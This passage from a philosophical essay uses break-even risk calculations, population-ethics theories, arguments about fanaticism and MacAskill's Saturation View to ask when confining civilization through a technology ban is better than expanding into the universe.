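If the limit applies to each moment, the lower end of the range disappears, because even people who already live near the ceiling would lose a great deal from extinction: all the later centuries. This helps anyone who wants both to care about the long-term future and to accept confinement. The drawback is that an expanding civilization may outlive a confined one.

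### Imperfect bans and imperfect expansion

The simple rule assumes that restraint is safe and that an expansion that avoids catastrophe achieves everything. Let q be the chance of catastrophe that remains under the ban (the r of the earlier discussion of imperfect bans), and let g be the expected value of going ahead if no catastrophe occurs, as a share of the best feasible future. Restraint is then worth (1 − q)f and going ahead is worth (1 − p)g. They are equally good when

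p* = 1 − (1 − q)f/g.

With q at 0 and g at 1, this reduces to the simple rule, which gives a p* of 20% when f is 0.8. For the same f, p* rises to 28% if the ban leaves a 10% risk, and falls to 11% if the ban is safe but g is 0.9. Whenever (1 − q)f is larger than g, p* is negative, so restraint is better even if going ahead carries no risk.

*Beyond Existential Risk* divides the effect of any action into two parts. Existential impact is the change in the chance of avoiding catastrophe, multiplied by the value of the future without the action. Trajectory impact is the change in the value of the future if no catastrophe occurs, multiplied by the chance of avoiding catastrophe with the action. Compared with going ahead, a ban has an existential impact of (p − q)g and a trajectory impact of (1 − q)(f − g). It is justified when the existential gain exceeds the trajectory loss. The strong world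 government that prevents bioterrorism has an existential impact of 0.01 and a trajectory impact of −0.05, so it is worse than going ahead by 0.04.

The value g is hard to estimate. MacAskill (2026), in *Supplement*, approximates the expected value of the future as S × F, where S is the chance of surviving this century without a near-total loss of value and F is the expected value of the future after that. He considers estimates of F from 0.01 to 0.5 reasonable and uses 0.1 as an illustration. F covers every way civilization might survive, including confined ones, so it is only a stand-in for g. If g were 0.1, restraint would be better at any level of risk under the logarithmic function, where f is 0.30, but under the square root a gamble with a one-in-ten-billion chance of success would still be justified.

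The rule also goes wrong if p and g vary together. MacAskill imagines that the world is equally likely to be well run, with F at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with F at 1% and a 38% risk. Multiplying the average F (10%) by the average chance of avoiding catastrophe (80%) gives going ahead a value of 0.08. But the well-run world contributes most of the value and also has the smaller risk, so the correct figure is 0.096. MacAskill uses the example to show that preventing a catastrophe is worth less than it seems, since a world that needed saving was probably badly run, and its expected F is only 1.9%. The example also implies that a ban with f at 0.05 is far worse than going ahead in the well-run world (0.05 against 0.19) and far better in the badly run one (0.05 against 0.006), though a badly run world is also less likely to run a ban well.

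Other civilizations make a smaller difference. MacAskill thinks there may be about an even chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe if nobody from Earth did. If they would use half of the resources as well as we would, and would share the resources equally with us if we met, then our expansion adds only three quarters of the value it appears to add, because a quarter of the resources would have been used well anyway. For linear value this multiplies f by 4/3, which hardly matters when f is 10⁻²².

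### Waste and the best uses of resources

A wasteful expansion has a low g, which strengthens the case for restraint. We might expect severe waste because the best uses of resources may be far better than typical ones, a claim that *Beyond Existential Risk* calls the extremity of the best. The paper uses "valorium" to mean whatever good yields the most moral value per unit of resources. If pleasure is all that matters, valorium could be the kind of computation that produces the most pleasure per joule. A civilization that filled the universe with anything else might then achieve less than a thousandth of the value that was possible.

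To see how much this helps a confined civilization, suppose that it uses its one star system perfectly while the expanding civilization wastes 99.9% of its resources. The waste then has the same effect as shrinking the expansion from 10²² star systems to 10¹⁹. The next table compares this with an expansion that has an even chance of producing nothing of value, for example because everyone everywhere adopts the same mistaken idea of a good life. The results are again direct calculations and assume a safe ban.

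| Value function | p* if expansion uses everything well | p* if expansion wastes 99.9% | p* if half of surviving expansions are worthless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 − 10⁻²² | 1 − 10⁻¹⁹ | 1 − 2 × 10⁻²² |
| Power, a = 0.1 | 99.4% | 98.7% | 98.7% |
| Power, a = 0.01 | 40% | 35% | restraint better at any risk |
| Logarithmic | 70% | 67% | 41% |
| Bounded, k = 1 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Bounded, k = 0.01 | 1% | 1% | restraint better at any risk |

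Waste within an expansion barely changes the break-even probability. Under any function that rises with the amount of resources used well, a safe expansion is better than restraint as long as it uses more than one star system well. An expansion that wastes 99.9% of its star systems still uses 10¹⁹ well. With bounded value, as Moorhouse and MacAskill note, a large civilization can make up for inefficiency through scale, or by getting things right rarely but often enough. On these views, g is low only if there is a real chance that the whole expansion fails, or if harms cancel out the good.

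This also limits the earlier point that errors common to both futures cancel out. They cancel for linear value and for power functions, where an error that reduces both civilizations' resources by the same fraction leaves f/g unchanged. For bounded value, such errors favor expansion. Suppose k is 0.01, measured in star systems devoted to the best use, and both civilizations achieve only a thousandth of the best efficiency. The confined civilization then has the equivalent of 0.001 star systems, and its value falls from 0.99 to 0.09, while the expanding one remains at the limit. The break-even probability rises from 1% to 91%. A ban that rules out the technology needed for the best uses would have the same effect.

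So it matters whether the best uses are that much better. *Beyond Existential Risk* turns the claim into a comparison of two averages, both taken over the uses to which people will probably put resources, assuming no early extinction. The first is the average efficiency of the uses that are at least 90% as efficient as the best of these. The second is the average efficiency of the uses that have positive value but are less than 90% as efficient as the 99.9th percentile. According to the paper, the second average is less than a thousandth of the first.

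Bertrand Russell and Fyodor Dostoevsky both gave testimony in its favor. Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and Dostoevsky wrote that a few seconds of the bliss he felt during his epileptic episodes were worth ten years of life. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect both of exaggerating. They also cite a preliminary survey by Andrés Gómez-Emilsson and Chris Percy, who asked people to compare their most intense experience with their second most intense. More than half said the first was at least twice as intense. If ratios between neighboring experiences are often that large, the best experiences may be far better than ordinary ones. But the survey depends on people's ability to put numbers on remembered feelings.

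Psychophysics, the study of how sensations relate to physical stimuli, suggests the opposite. The perceived strength of light, sound and weight grows roughly with the logarithm of the stimulus, and there is some evidence that pleasant feelings do too. Both patterns could hold, with pleasure leveling off within each kind of experience while some kinds are vastly better than others. Holding newborn twins may be less than twice as good as holding one baby, and either may be many times better than eating ice cream.

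People's choices also count against the claim. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a choice between ten years as good as the best moments of your life and three days of the best possible experience, with the rest of the ten years neutral on balance. Three days are about a twelve-hundredth of ten years, so anyone who prefers the first option implies that the best possible experience is not a thousand times better than the best available today. However, humans may be poor judges of this. Evolution favored a capacity for terrible pain over one for comparable joy, because an animal can lose all its chances of reproducing within minutes but cannot gain as much in that time. Minds designed differently could have much better peak experiences.

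The fact that almost every possible arrangement of matter is worthless does not establish the claim, because people do not choose arrangements at random. General Motors makes working cars, for example, even though almost no arrangement of matter is a working car.

Moorhouse and MacAskill hold that anyone who is merely unsure whether the best uses are extremely good should expect them to be, because the possibility that they are raises the average. The later paper shows that this reasoning can make the expected value undefined. Suppose you give some credence to the best uses being ten times better than the rest, and less to their being a thousand times better. You should then also give some credence to a hundred thousand times, and to ten billion times. If your credence falls more slowly than the stakes rise, each more extreme possibility adds more to the expected value than the one before,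 and the total grows without limit. An argument with this result gives too much weight to extreme possibilities.

In 2025, Moorhouse and MacAskill thought a very wide spread between the best and typical uses was likely, but by January 2026 *Beyond Existential Risk* recommended agnosticism about it. The change matters less for the ban than one might expect. If value is linear, g would have to be around 10⁻²² for a safe expansion to be as bad as confinement, and even an extreme gap between the best and typical uses would not make g nearly that small. If value is bounded at a low level, the scale of the expansion makes up for the waste.

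## Theories on which more good lives add less and less value

The half-saturation points in these calculations are arbitrary. Justifying one requires a theory of how a population's value depends on its size. Population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that ranks outcomes containing different numbers of people, offers several such theories.

To compare these theories, suppose people live equally well whether their civilization stays at home or expands. Newberry's estimate for the solar system is 10²⁷ lives, and the same number around each of 10²² stars makes 10⁴⁹. Bostrom's estimate for a civilization confined to Earth is 10¹⁶. In the formulas, N is the number of lives and Q is their average wellbeing, where 0 is a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it.

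### The total view and critical levels

On the total view, a population's value is the number of lives times their average wellbeing (N × Q). Each additional happy life adds its own wellbeing, however many lives already exist. The solar-system civilization keeps 10⁻²² of the value, and the one on Earth keeps 10⁻³³.

The classic objection to adding up the value of lives comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). If value is a sum, then for any population of people with wonderful lives, some much larger population of people with lives barely worth living is better. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. An expanding civilization could easily reach such a population. If the 10⁴⁹ settlers each had only a thousandth of the wellbeing of a person in a confined paradise, their total wellbeing would still be 10¹⁹ times as high.

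Defenders of the total view reply that nobody can picture such numbers, and that a life barely worth living is by definition good for the person living it. They add that the conclusion follows from premises weaker than their own. If ten billion people have a wellbeing of 100, adding ten billion others at 90, without harming anyone, does not seem to make things worse. Moving all twenty billion to 96 then looks like an improvement, because it raises both the average and the total and removes the inequality. Repeating these steps enough times produces an enormous population in which each person's wellbeing is close to zero.

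Critical-level views avoid the conclusion by giving a population the value N × (Q − c), so a life adds value only to the extent that its welfare exceeds c. MacAskill notes that such a view can be read as the total view combined with the claim that death is bad in itself. A critical level makes almost no difference to the effect of a ban. If people in both civilizations are equally far above c, the factor (Q − c) cancels and f is still 10⁻²². In the logarithmic model of welfare, a critical level of 1 raises the best standard of living from 2.7 to 7.4 units of resources per person, so both civilizations should have fewer and richer people, but the ratio between them stays the same.

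The level c matters only if the settlers' wellbeing falls below it. Each settler then subtracts value, and expansion is far worse than extinction. Counting such lives as negative is also the theory's weak point, because it implies that creating one person in lifelong agony can be better than creating a great many people with good lives below c. Philosophers call this the Sadistic Conclusion. Critical-range theories avoid it with a band of wellbeing in which an extra life makes the world neither better nor worse nor exactly as good. If the settlers' lives fell in that band, expansion and restraint would be incomparable, and there would be no break-even probability.

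### The average view and variable-value views

On the average view, the value of a population is its average wellbeing, Q, so an extra happy life adds value only if it is happier than the average. Even if confinement doesn't change future people's wellbeing, f is below 1, because the average also covers the roughly 10¹¹ people born so far. Extinction now would leave the average at their level, so value is measured from there. Suppose their average wellbeing is 1 and all future people, confined or not, have a wellbeing of 10. If n more people live, the average rises by 9 × n/(n + 10¹¹). For any realistic expansion this rise is very nearly 9, so f is very nearly n/(n + 10¹¹), where n is the number of future people if civilization stays confined.

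This is the bounded function again, with the number of past lives as the half-saturation point. Philosophers usually choose this point, but here it is set by a fact about the world. With 10¹⁶ lives on Earth, f is 0.99999, so a 0.001% chance of extinction is enough to justify a ban. Small differences in average wellbeing matter much more. If expansion raised average wellbeing to 11 while confined people stayed at 10, f would be 0.9 and the break-even probability 10%.

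Few philosophers accept the average view. It implies that if a world's only inhabitant is in agony, adding a million people in slightly milder agony improves that world. It also ranks a single ecstatic person above ten billion people who are almost as happy.

Thomas Hurka (1983), in *Value and Population Size*, and Yew-Kwang Ng (1989), in *What Should We Do About Future Generations?*, examined a compromise between the total and average views. On these variable-value views, a population's value is Q × g(N), where Q is average wellbeing, N is the number of people, and g rises with N ever more slowly towards a limit. One more happy person matters a great deal if only ten people will ever live, but very little if a hundred billion will. These views therefore resemble the total view for small populations and the average view for large ones.

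With g(N) = N/(N + K), f has the same formula as under a limit on the whole of history, so a civilization on Earth again keeps nearly all the value if K is a trillion. If K is 10²⁰, it keeps only 0.0001 of the value, while a civilization that fills the solar system still keeps nearly all of it. The theory doesn't determine K.

Ng also proved that no theory can meet three attractive demands: avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, never count the mere addition of good lives as a loss, and prefer an equal distribution when it has both a higher total and a higher average. Variable-value views reject the second demand. With K at a trillion, nine trillion people at a wellbeing of 100 have a value of 90. Adding nine trillion more at 10, without harming anyone, lowers the value to 52. Likewise, an expansion that lowered average wellbeing from 100 to 90 would be no better than a confined civilization of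 nine trillion at 100, even if the expansion were perfectly safe.

### Limits on the value of a total

Another way to make value level off is to add up wellbeing first and apply the limit afterwards. *Beyond Existential Risk* defines bounded total utilitarianism as V = F(sum of wellbeing), where F always rises but has an upper limit. The paper's example is the hyperbolic tangent, which is nearly linear at first and then quickly levels off toward 1.

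Because F always rises, this theory ranks any two certain outcomes exactly as the total view does. It therefore implies the Repugnant Conclusion and favors a risk-free expansion over restraint. It differs from the total view only in how it ranks gambles. Someone who wants a limit because of the Repugnant Conclusion has a reason to adopt a variable-value view but not a bounded total.

The two theories also give different results for harsh bans. Suppose enforcing the ban halves everyone's wellbeing on Earth. On a variable-value view, f falls by half. On a bounded total view with K equal to the wellbeing of a trillion good lives, f falls only from 0.9999 to 0.9998, because such a large population is close to the limit at either standard of living. So if the limit on the total is low, confinement loses little value, partly because the quality of the confined lives hardly matters.

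The shape of F matters as well, and intuitions about the value of Common-sense utopia can't settle it, because different curves can give it the same value. Suppose that value is 0.8, where 1 is the upper limit. Under x/(x + k), a utopia with ten times as much wellbeing has a value of 0.976, so its people should accept up to a 2.4% risk of extinction for a chance at the whole accessible universe. Under tanh, its value is within a billionth of the limit, so they should refuse even a one-in-a-billion risk.

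Parfit considered limiting the value of quantity within each period while putting no limit on the badness of suffering. He imagined an enormous population in which nearly everyone has an excellent life, but one person in every ten billion suffers so much that their life is not worth living. If they all live in the same century, the good reaches its limit, the suffering keeps adding up, and the outcome is very bad. If the same people live ten billion at a time over many centuries, the outcome is very good. Parfit called this absurd, since the people and their lives are the same in both cases. The crowded century resembles a settled universe and the long sequence resembles a confined civilization, so anyone who defends a ban by limiting value per period relies on the distinction he rejected.

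The table gives the share each formula implies, counting the 10¹¹ people who have already lived. Future lives are assumed to be better than past ones for the average view and equally good for the other views. The last row adds a logarithmic formula as another option.

| Theory | Value | f, solar system (calculated) | f, Earth alone (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | N × Q | 10⁻²² | 10⁻³³ |
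| Critical-level | N × (Q − c) | 10⁻²² | 10⁻³³ |
| Average | Q | almost 1 | 0.99999 |
| Variable-value or bounded total, K = 10¹² lives | Q × N/(N + K), or NQ/(NQ + K) | almost 1 | 0.9999 |
| The same, K = 10²⁰ lives | as above | almost 1 | 0.0001 |
| Logarithm of the total | ln(N × Q) | 0.42 | 0.13 |

### Views on which size hardly matters

Person-affecting views deny that creating happy people makes the world better in itself. On a common version, one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for someone, and people gain nothing by coming into existence. Jan Narveson summed up the attitude as being in favor of making people happy but neutral about making happy people.

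These views leave the vast future populations out of the comparison, but they do not always favor restraint. If the catastrophe is several centuries away, it affects nobody alive today, so all the futures are equally good and f is zero divided by zero. If it could happen in our lifetimes, f depends on what each future gives to people who already exist. Suppose they have 40 good years left under the ban, while going ahead would bring medical advances that give them 400. Then f is 0.1, and going ahead is worth up to a 90% risk of killing everyone. This result does not depend on how small the confined civilization is.

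Other philosophers care whether humanity continues, but not how large it becomes. In *On Becoming Extinct* (2002), James Lenman doubts that there is an impersonal reason to want our extinction to come later rather than sooner, and traces our concern to attachments formed within our own generation. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Samuel Scheffler asks readers to imagine learning that the Earth will be destroyed thirty days after their own peaceful death. He argues that many of our projects would lose their point, so we depend on the survival of people we will never meet. In *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017), Johann Frick argues that humanity is valuable for its own sake. Valuing something in this way is a reason to preserve it, but not necessarily to make more of it, just as someone who values tigers wants the species to survive without wanting as many tigers as possible.

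None of the three proposes a formula. If humanity only has to survive for a long time, f is close to 1 and a ban that prevents extinction is easy to justify. If each further age of survival matters equally, f is the ratio of the two lifetimes, which may be very small. Concern for survival can even favor expansion, since a species spread over many star systems is harder to wipe out.

### The case for an upper limit

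The other main reason to limit value comes from gambles. The St Petersburg game gives 2 units of value with probability 1/2, 4 units with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite. Someone who thinks value is unbounded and ranks gambles by expected value should give up any finite good to play, even though half the time the game gives only 2 units. If value has an upper limit, the payoffs cannot keep doubling, and the expected value is finite.

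Beckstead and Thomas reach a similar problem through small steps. A dying person holds a ticket that guarantees one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999, and then keeps offering trades that each multiply the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, the ticket is worth 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years but has less than a 1 in 10²¹ chance of working. Each trade looks excellent, but together they replace a certain year of happy life with almost certain death.

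Beckstead and Thomas conclude that every theory must be timid, be reckless, or deny that betterness is transitive. On a timid theory, some trade in the series is not worth making, however large the prize. On a reckless theory, their term for a fanatical one, every trade is worth making. If betterness is not transitive, each ticket can be better than the one before without the last being better than the first. For anyone who ranks simple gambles by expected value, a theory is timid exactly when value has an upper limit and reckless exactly when it has none.

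The devil's offer supports a ban much less than it supports a limit in general. Like the trades in the Lifespan Dilemma, the series of tenfold steps ends at the accessible universe. At 0.1% for each of the 22 steps, the total risk of extinction is only 2.2%, so the tiny probabilities that make the devil's last ticket look insane never arise. A limit far above the value of the accessible universe would stop fanaticism as well as a low one, and it would leave f near 10⁻²².

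If the limit is low enough to favor a ban, a civilization has to refuse trades near the start of the series, where they look best. With a half-saturation point k of one star system, it should stop at a thousand star systems rather than take a 0.1% risk to reach ten thousand. With k at 0.01, it should stop at ten star systems. The strongest support for such a low limit is still the intuition that Common-sense utopia is too good to risk on a gamble that will probably fail.

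### What each option gives up

Putting an upper limit on value has drawbacks even for people who are willing to refuse the devil. Beckstead and Thomas describe two gambles on a fair coin, in a case where ten billion years of happy life would already bring a person extremely close to the limit.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10¹⁰ years of happy life | an hour of misery |
| B | 10⁸⁰ years of happy life | an hour and one second of misery |

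The limit makes A better, because the extra 70 powers of ten add less value than one second of misery removes. The comparison involves no tiny probabilities, so the verdict cannot be defended as sensible caution about long shots.

A chain of improvements raises the same problem. A rescue with a 10% chance of saving a thousand lives seems much better if it is altered to save ten thousand lives in 99% of the cases where it would have worked, and 999 in the rest. After a thousand such changes, each multiplying the larger number by ten and taking one life from the smaller, the rescue has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and otherwise saves none. Anyone who accepts a limit on value that makes this no better than the original rescue must either deny that at least one of the changes is an improvement or reject transitivity.

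A limit also favors some long shots. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians are almost certain that the past was equally good, but cannot rule out a conspiracy that hid its horrors. If the historians are right, the world is already near the limit and helping everyone alive adds almost nothing. It may then be better to choose an action that helps only a few people, and only if the conspiracy is real. A confined civilization that accepted the limit to justify its ban would face choices like this for as long as it lasted.

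Unbounded value has a different kind of problem. The St Petersburg game is better than each of its possible results, so whatever the player wins, they would rather have a new game, even though the new game is no better than the old one. Beckstead and Thomas show that this problem doesn't depend on expected value. Every fanatical theory must either allow a gamble that is better than all of its own outcomes, or deny that a gamble is at least as good as another when it always turns out at least as well. They add that a fanatic should prefer any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, to any finite good. A civilization that reasoned this way would decide about a ban based on which option was more likely to produce infinite value, and the number of galaxies would hardly matter.

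Some people keep unbounded value but change how they evaluate gambles. One method ignores outcomes in the tails of a distribution, except to break ties. With a threshold of 1 in 100,000, the total view would still recommend expansion at a 99.99% risk of extinction. The method also gives absurd results near the threshold, such as ranking a chance of creating one life above a chance of creating 10⁸⁰ lives that is lower by only trillionths of a percent. Another method weights good outcomes by a function of their probability. If it squares probabilities, a civilization on the total view should expand when its chance of success is above 10⁻¹¹, instead of 10⁻²². Neither change makes a ban reasonable at realistic levels of risk.

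Giving up transitivity blocks the devil's argument but also removes the ranking on which f depends. MacAskill notes that one can also accept that a fanatical gamble is better and hold that taking it is forbidden. A ban can then be right even though f is almost 0, but defenders of this position must explain why people should choose a prospect they believe is far worse.

### Whether the arguments for fanaticism succeed

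Beckstead and Thomas also argue that limits make choices depend on distant lives in strange ways. Jeffrey Sanford Russell turns this into a short proof in *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (2021). A chance of creating an enormous number of happy lives is clearly better than a much smaller chance of creating a few. Suppose that a few lives will exist in a distant galaxy exactly when the first gamble would succeed. Counting everyone, the choice is then between some chance of an enormous population and a slightly higher chance of a small one. If the distant lives are irrelevant, the first gamble must still be better, and repeating the step leads to fanaticism.

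However, Russell shows that separability, the principle behind the proof, fails. Let W be a lottery that creates 2, 4, 8 and so on happy lives with the St Petersburg probabilities. Let X and Y have the same probabilities but create one fewer life in each case: 1, 3, 7 and so on. W is better than both X and Y. If distant lives are irrelevant, then W here and W in a distant galaxy must be better than X here and Y there.

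But an extra coin can link X and Y. On heads, X creates 1 life and Y creates one less than twice W's result, and on tails they swap. Each lottery still has the right probabilities, but together they always create twice W's result. Two copies of W tied to the same flips also create twice W's result. The principle therefore implies that one prospect is better than another that creates the same number of lives in every case.

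The proof of fanaticism can still work if the principle applies only to gambles with finitely many outcomes, where this contradiction does not arise. But Russell sees no obvious reason why the principle should hold for these gambles and fail for others. The alternative is to keep the principle for all gambles and deny that gains in one region can always make up for losses in another. In Russell's model, value here and value far away each have a limit, and the two are added together. Fanaticism is then false, and distant lives don't affect local choices.

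The effect of a ban under this model depends on how large a region each limit covers. If one limit covers everything we could ever affect, a confined civilization may come close to it. If each galaxy has its own limit, value is still bounded and separable, but it grows in proportion to the number of galaxies. A civilization confined to one of 20 billion galaxies then keeps at most one 20-billionth of the value, even if its own galaxy is as good as it can be.

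Russell finds a similar instability in an argument by Hayden Wilkinson about someone who is unsure how many people flourished in the ancient Indus Valley. If this person rejects fanaticism, they can find a risky option better given their uncertainty, while knowing that nothing they could discover about the valley would leave it better. Wilkinson thinks this is more absurd than fanaticism. But he relies on the rule that an option cannot be better if no answer to some question would make it better, and this rule conflicts with fanaticism once St Petersburg lotteries are available. Russell does not claim to know whether fanaticism is true.

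A newer argument, from Kowalczyk's *Saving Fanaticism*, does not involve distant populations. A rescue boat must choose between an island with one person, which it is certain to reach, and an island with four, which it has a one-in-three chance of reaching. Suppose nobody knows which of the five people is alone. Heading for the small island gives each of them a 3/15 chance of survival, and heading for the large one gives each 4/15. The large island is therefore better for everyone, and learning who is on which island should not change that, since it doesn't matter who is saved. The same reasoning works for any numbers, so it implies that any certain rescue is worse than a tiny chance of saving enough people.

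This is a strong objection to a limit on the value of saving lives, and it doesn't assume utilitarianism or neutrality about risk. But it doesn't apply to the settlers of other galaxies, because the principle concerns people who face death and would benefit from a better chance of surviving. Someone could hold that saving lives never loses value while creating them does. That view fits a ban better than a single limit on total wellbeing does, because a single limit treats both kinds of benefit alike.

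Kowalczyk also suggests why people may be right to hesitate over particular fanatical choices. Estimates have margins of error, and when a probability is tiny, even a very small margin can change the expected result ninefold. A civilization that accepts the total view would need to know whether its chance of successful expansion was above or below 10⁻²², and nobody can estimate a probability that precisely. However, the chances of success that people seriously debate are so far above this threshold that the uncertainty doesn't strengthen the case for restraint.

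### Concave value without a limit

Moorhouse and MacAskill object that views on which value is concave but unbounded are fanatical. They also consider these views less plausible and "fussier" than bounded ones, meaning that fewer futures count as close to the best.

Logarithmic value is a counterexample to the charge of fussiness. If the unit is the sunlight reaching Earth, a civilization has half of all achievable value once it uses about two million of the 10²² star systems well. A bounded view is fussier than that if its half-saturation point is above two million star systems but still far below the total. If the logarithm applies to the number of lives ever lived, a solar-system civilization keeps 0.42 of the value still to be gained, and one confined to Earth keeps 0.13. On this view, neither future is worth exchanging for a 0.1% chance of the best one, so the intuition about Common-sense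 utopia counts against linear value but not against the logarithm.

Someone who values years of life logarithmically accepts 999 of the devil's tenfold offers and then stops, with a 37% chance of getting 10⁹⁹⁹ years. That choice is bold but hardly insane. Only prizes that grow much faster, like those in the Lifespan Dilemma, lead such a person to near-certain death.

The charge of fanaticism is still correct in principle and can matter in practice. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that unknown physics would let an expanding civilization create 10 to the power of ten billion lives. Even after the logarithm is taken and multiplied by a millionth, this possibility is worth more than 200 times as much as filling the accessible universe, and f for the solar system falls from 0.42 to about 0.002. A defender of the logarithm therefore needs a reason to give such possibilities almost no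 credence or to leave them out. Given such a reason and a safe ban, confinement to the solar system is better once the risk of catastrophe passes 58%.

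## The value of variety and the Saturation View

On most of these theories, the value of a population depends only on how many lives it contains and how good they are. The millionth copy of an excellent life then counts for as much as an excellent life of a new kind. If copies add less, value could level off as a civilization runs out of new kinds of good life, which would give a reason for an upper limit. MacAskill and Christian Tarsney developed a theory built on this idea. MacAskill published it in April 2026 as a first draft, Forethought's *The Saturation View*, and the two are preparing a joint academic paper.

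### A future of identical lives

The draft compares two worlds with the same vast number of people. In Variety, everyone has a very good life, the best lives are only modestly better than the worst, and hardly any two people are alike in body, character, interests or achievements. In Homogeneity, everyone is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety and lives an identical life. MacAskill finds Variety better.

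Standard theories rank Homogeneity above Variety. Homogeneity has a higher total, a higher average and perfect equality. This ranking follows from two principles that almost all of these theories include. Pareto holds that if the same people exist in two worlds, and one world is better for some of them and worse for none, that world is better. Anonymity holds that two worlds with the same number of people at each level of wellbeing are equally good. By Pareto, raising everyone in Variety to the level of its best-off person, while keeping their lives different, is an improvement. The improved world has the same levels of wellbeing as Homogeneity, so by Anonymity the two are equally good, and Homogeneity is better than Variety. MacAskill therefore keeps both principles only for comparisons in which the kinds of lives stay the same.

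Nobody has yet faced this choice, but designers of digital minds might. They could search for the mind that produces the most wellbeing per unit of resources and copy it perfectly. On the total view, the best use of the accessible universe would be to fill it with such copies.

### Four arguments for variety

The first argument is a thought experiment about a possible moment of love or insight far better than anything anyone has felt so far. Another possible moment is very slightly better and takes the same resources to create, so a civilization that maximizes total wellbeing repeats the better one almost endlessly and never creates the first. MacAskill considers this a tremendous loss. He places the intuition in a tradition from Plato to Leibniz, which held that a perfect God would create many kinds of worthwhile beings, not just the best kind.

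He also appeals to choices within a single life. If they could live an enormously long life, most people would prefer many different wonderful experiences to endless repetition of the best one, even if they were guaranteed never to be bored. One well-known way of making ethics impartial is to ask which world you would choose if you had to live through every life in it. This test suggests that if variety matters within a life, it also matters across lives.

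A third argument is an analogy with art and achievement. Michelangelo's original *David* is worth more than any replica, and the first journey to the South Pole was a greater achievement than the thousandth. Experiences may be similar. Finally, MacAskill argues that valuing variety helps to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion and fanaticism. A commenter on his EA Forum summary pointed out that this supports the whole theory more than variety itself.

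Many critics think variety is good only for its effects: it relieves boredom, encourages discovery and protects people who may be wrong about what is valuable. The two worlds are supposed to be the same in all these ways, but another EA Forum commenter suspects that people cannot keep this in mind and so picture Homogeneity as dull, even though its inhabitants' high wellbeing already takes any dullness into account.

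A commenter on the LessWrong copy of MacAskill's replies imagines choosing between an amazing experience and a slightly less amazing one, knowing they will remember neither, and says they would pick the amazing one every time. This case is closer to Homogeneity than a long life with continuous memory is, because the copies in Homogeneity don't remember one another's lives. It weakens the argument from choices within a life, though someone could still want their life as a whole to contain both experiences.

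A reader of *The Saturation View: responses to the comments*, MacAskill's follow-up post, replies differently, accepting the discomfort with copies but arguing that it depends on what is copied. If good relationships are part of wellbeing and require people who differ from each other, nobody could live an excellent life among clones. The best thing to copy would then be a whole community or an improved Earth, and repeating a rich and varied planet seems much less bad than repeating one person. Anyone who agrees has little reason to think that value levels off once a civilization has filled its first planet.

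### How the theory turns lives into value

The theory's basic units can be whole lives or smaller things, such as single experiences. It computes the value of a world in five steps.

1. Every unit has a type, which consists of its qualities. For an experience, these include whether it feels like joy or awe, how complex it is and what it is about. How good it is for the person is not part of the type.
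2. A distance between types represents similarity, and a measure gives each group of types a size. Together they form a landscape of possible lives or experiences.
3. Each unit adds intensity to its own point in the landscape, in proportion to its wellbeing, and usually smaller amounts to the points nearby. Beyond a certain distance it adds nothing.
4. A saturating function, φ, turns the intensity at each point into a number between 0 and 1. It rises ever more slowly as the intensity grows and never passes 1.
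5. The value of the world is the sum of these numbers over the whole landscape, with each point weighted by the most value it can contribute.

In symbols, V = ∫ C(s) φ(I(s)) dμ(s), where I(s) is the intensity at point s, C(s) is the most that point can contribute, and μ is the measure of size. Suffering is calculated separately in the same way, and MacAskill's default version subtracts the result.

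MacAskill compares the landscape to a color wheel under an array of tiny lights. Each good experience sends current to the lights above its own color and neighboring colors. More current always makes a light brighter, but by less each time, so the best future lights the whole wheel.

Total value is bounded because φ never exceeds 1 and the weights C(s) have a finite sum. To block the Repugnant Conclusion, the Saturation View adds the condition that barely good experiences, however many there are, can light only a small part of the landscape.

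### The nine-cell model

A simplified version has nine types in a three-by-three grid. The eight outer cells stand for experiences that are clearly good or clearly bad, and the middle cell for those that are barely either. An experience of an outer type divides its wellbeing equally between its own cell and every cell that touches it, including diagonally, which makes four cells for a corner type and six for a type in the middle of a side. The value of a cell is x/(x + 1), where x is the intensity it receives, and the value of the world is the sum of the nine cells' values.

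Suppose a corner type has 8 units of wellbeing and the side type next to it has 6. The corner type adds 2 units to each of its four cells, and the side type adds 1 unit to each of its six. The side type's six cells include all four of the corner type's, so four cells have an intensity of 3 and two have an intensity of 1. A cell's value is 0.75 at intensity 3 and 0.5 at intensity 1, so the total value is 4 × 0.75 + 2 × 0.5 = 4.

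If all the wellbeing, W, goes into copies of one side type, each of its six cells receives W/6, and the total value is 6W/(W + 6). The value is 3 with 6 units and about 5.5 with 60, and it never reaches 6, however many copies exist. Copies of a corner type never reach 4. If the wellbeing is spread over all eight outer types, every cell receives more as W grows, and the total approaches 9. Just 20 units spread evenly over the eight types have a value slightly above 6, which is more than any number of copies of a single outer type can reach.

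### Bans that exclude kinds of minds

A ban can exclude kinds of minds as well as resources. A civilization that permanently gives up artificial intelligence, or the alteration of human brains, may never have some experiences that these would make possible. On the total view, such a ban matters only through its effect on the amount of wellbeing, but on the Saturation View it also limits the share of cosmic value the civilization can keep, however many resources it has.

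The next table shows this limit in the nine-cell model, assuming a safe ban, unlimited resources for the restrained civilization, and an expansion that comes close to the full value of 9.

| Kinds of experience the ban allows | Cells reached | Largest possible f (calculated) | Smallest possible p* (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only barely good ones | 1 | 0.11 | 89% |
| One corner type | 4 | 0.44 | 56% |
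| One side type | 6 | 0.67 | 33% |
| Two side types that touch diagonally | 8 | 0.89 | 11% |
| Two opposite side types | 9 | almost 1 | almost 0% |

A civilization with only one type thus keeps at most two thirds of the value, even with as much matter and energy as an expanding one. The last row overstates how much value two types could achieve, because they cover the whole grid only when each covers so much of it. In the full theory, each type covers a tiny part of the landscape, so a ban that left two types, or even two thousand, would exclude nearly all of it.

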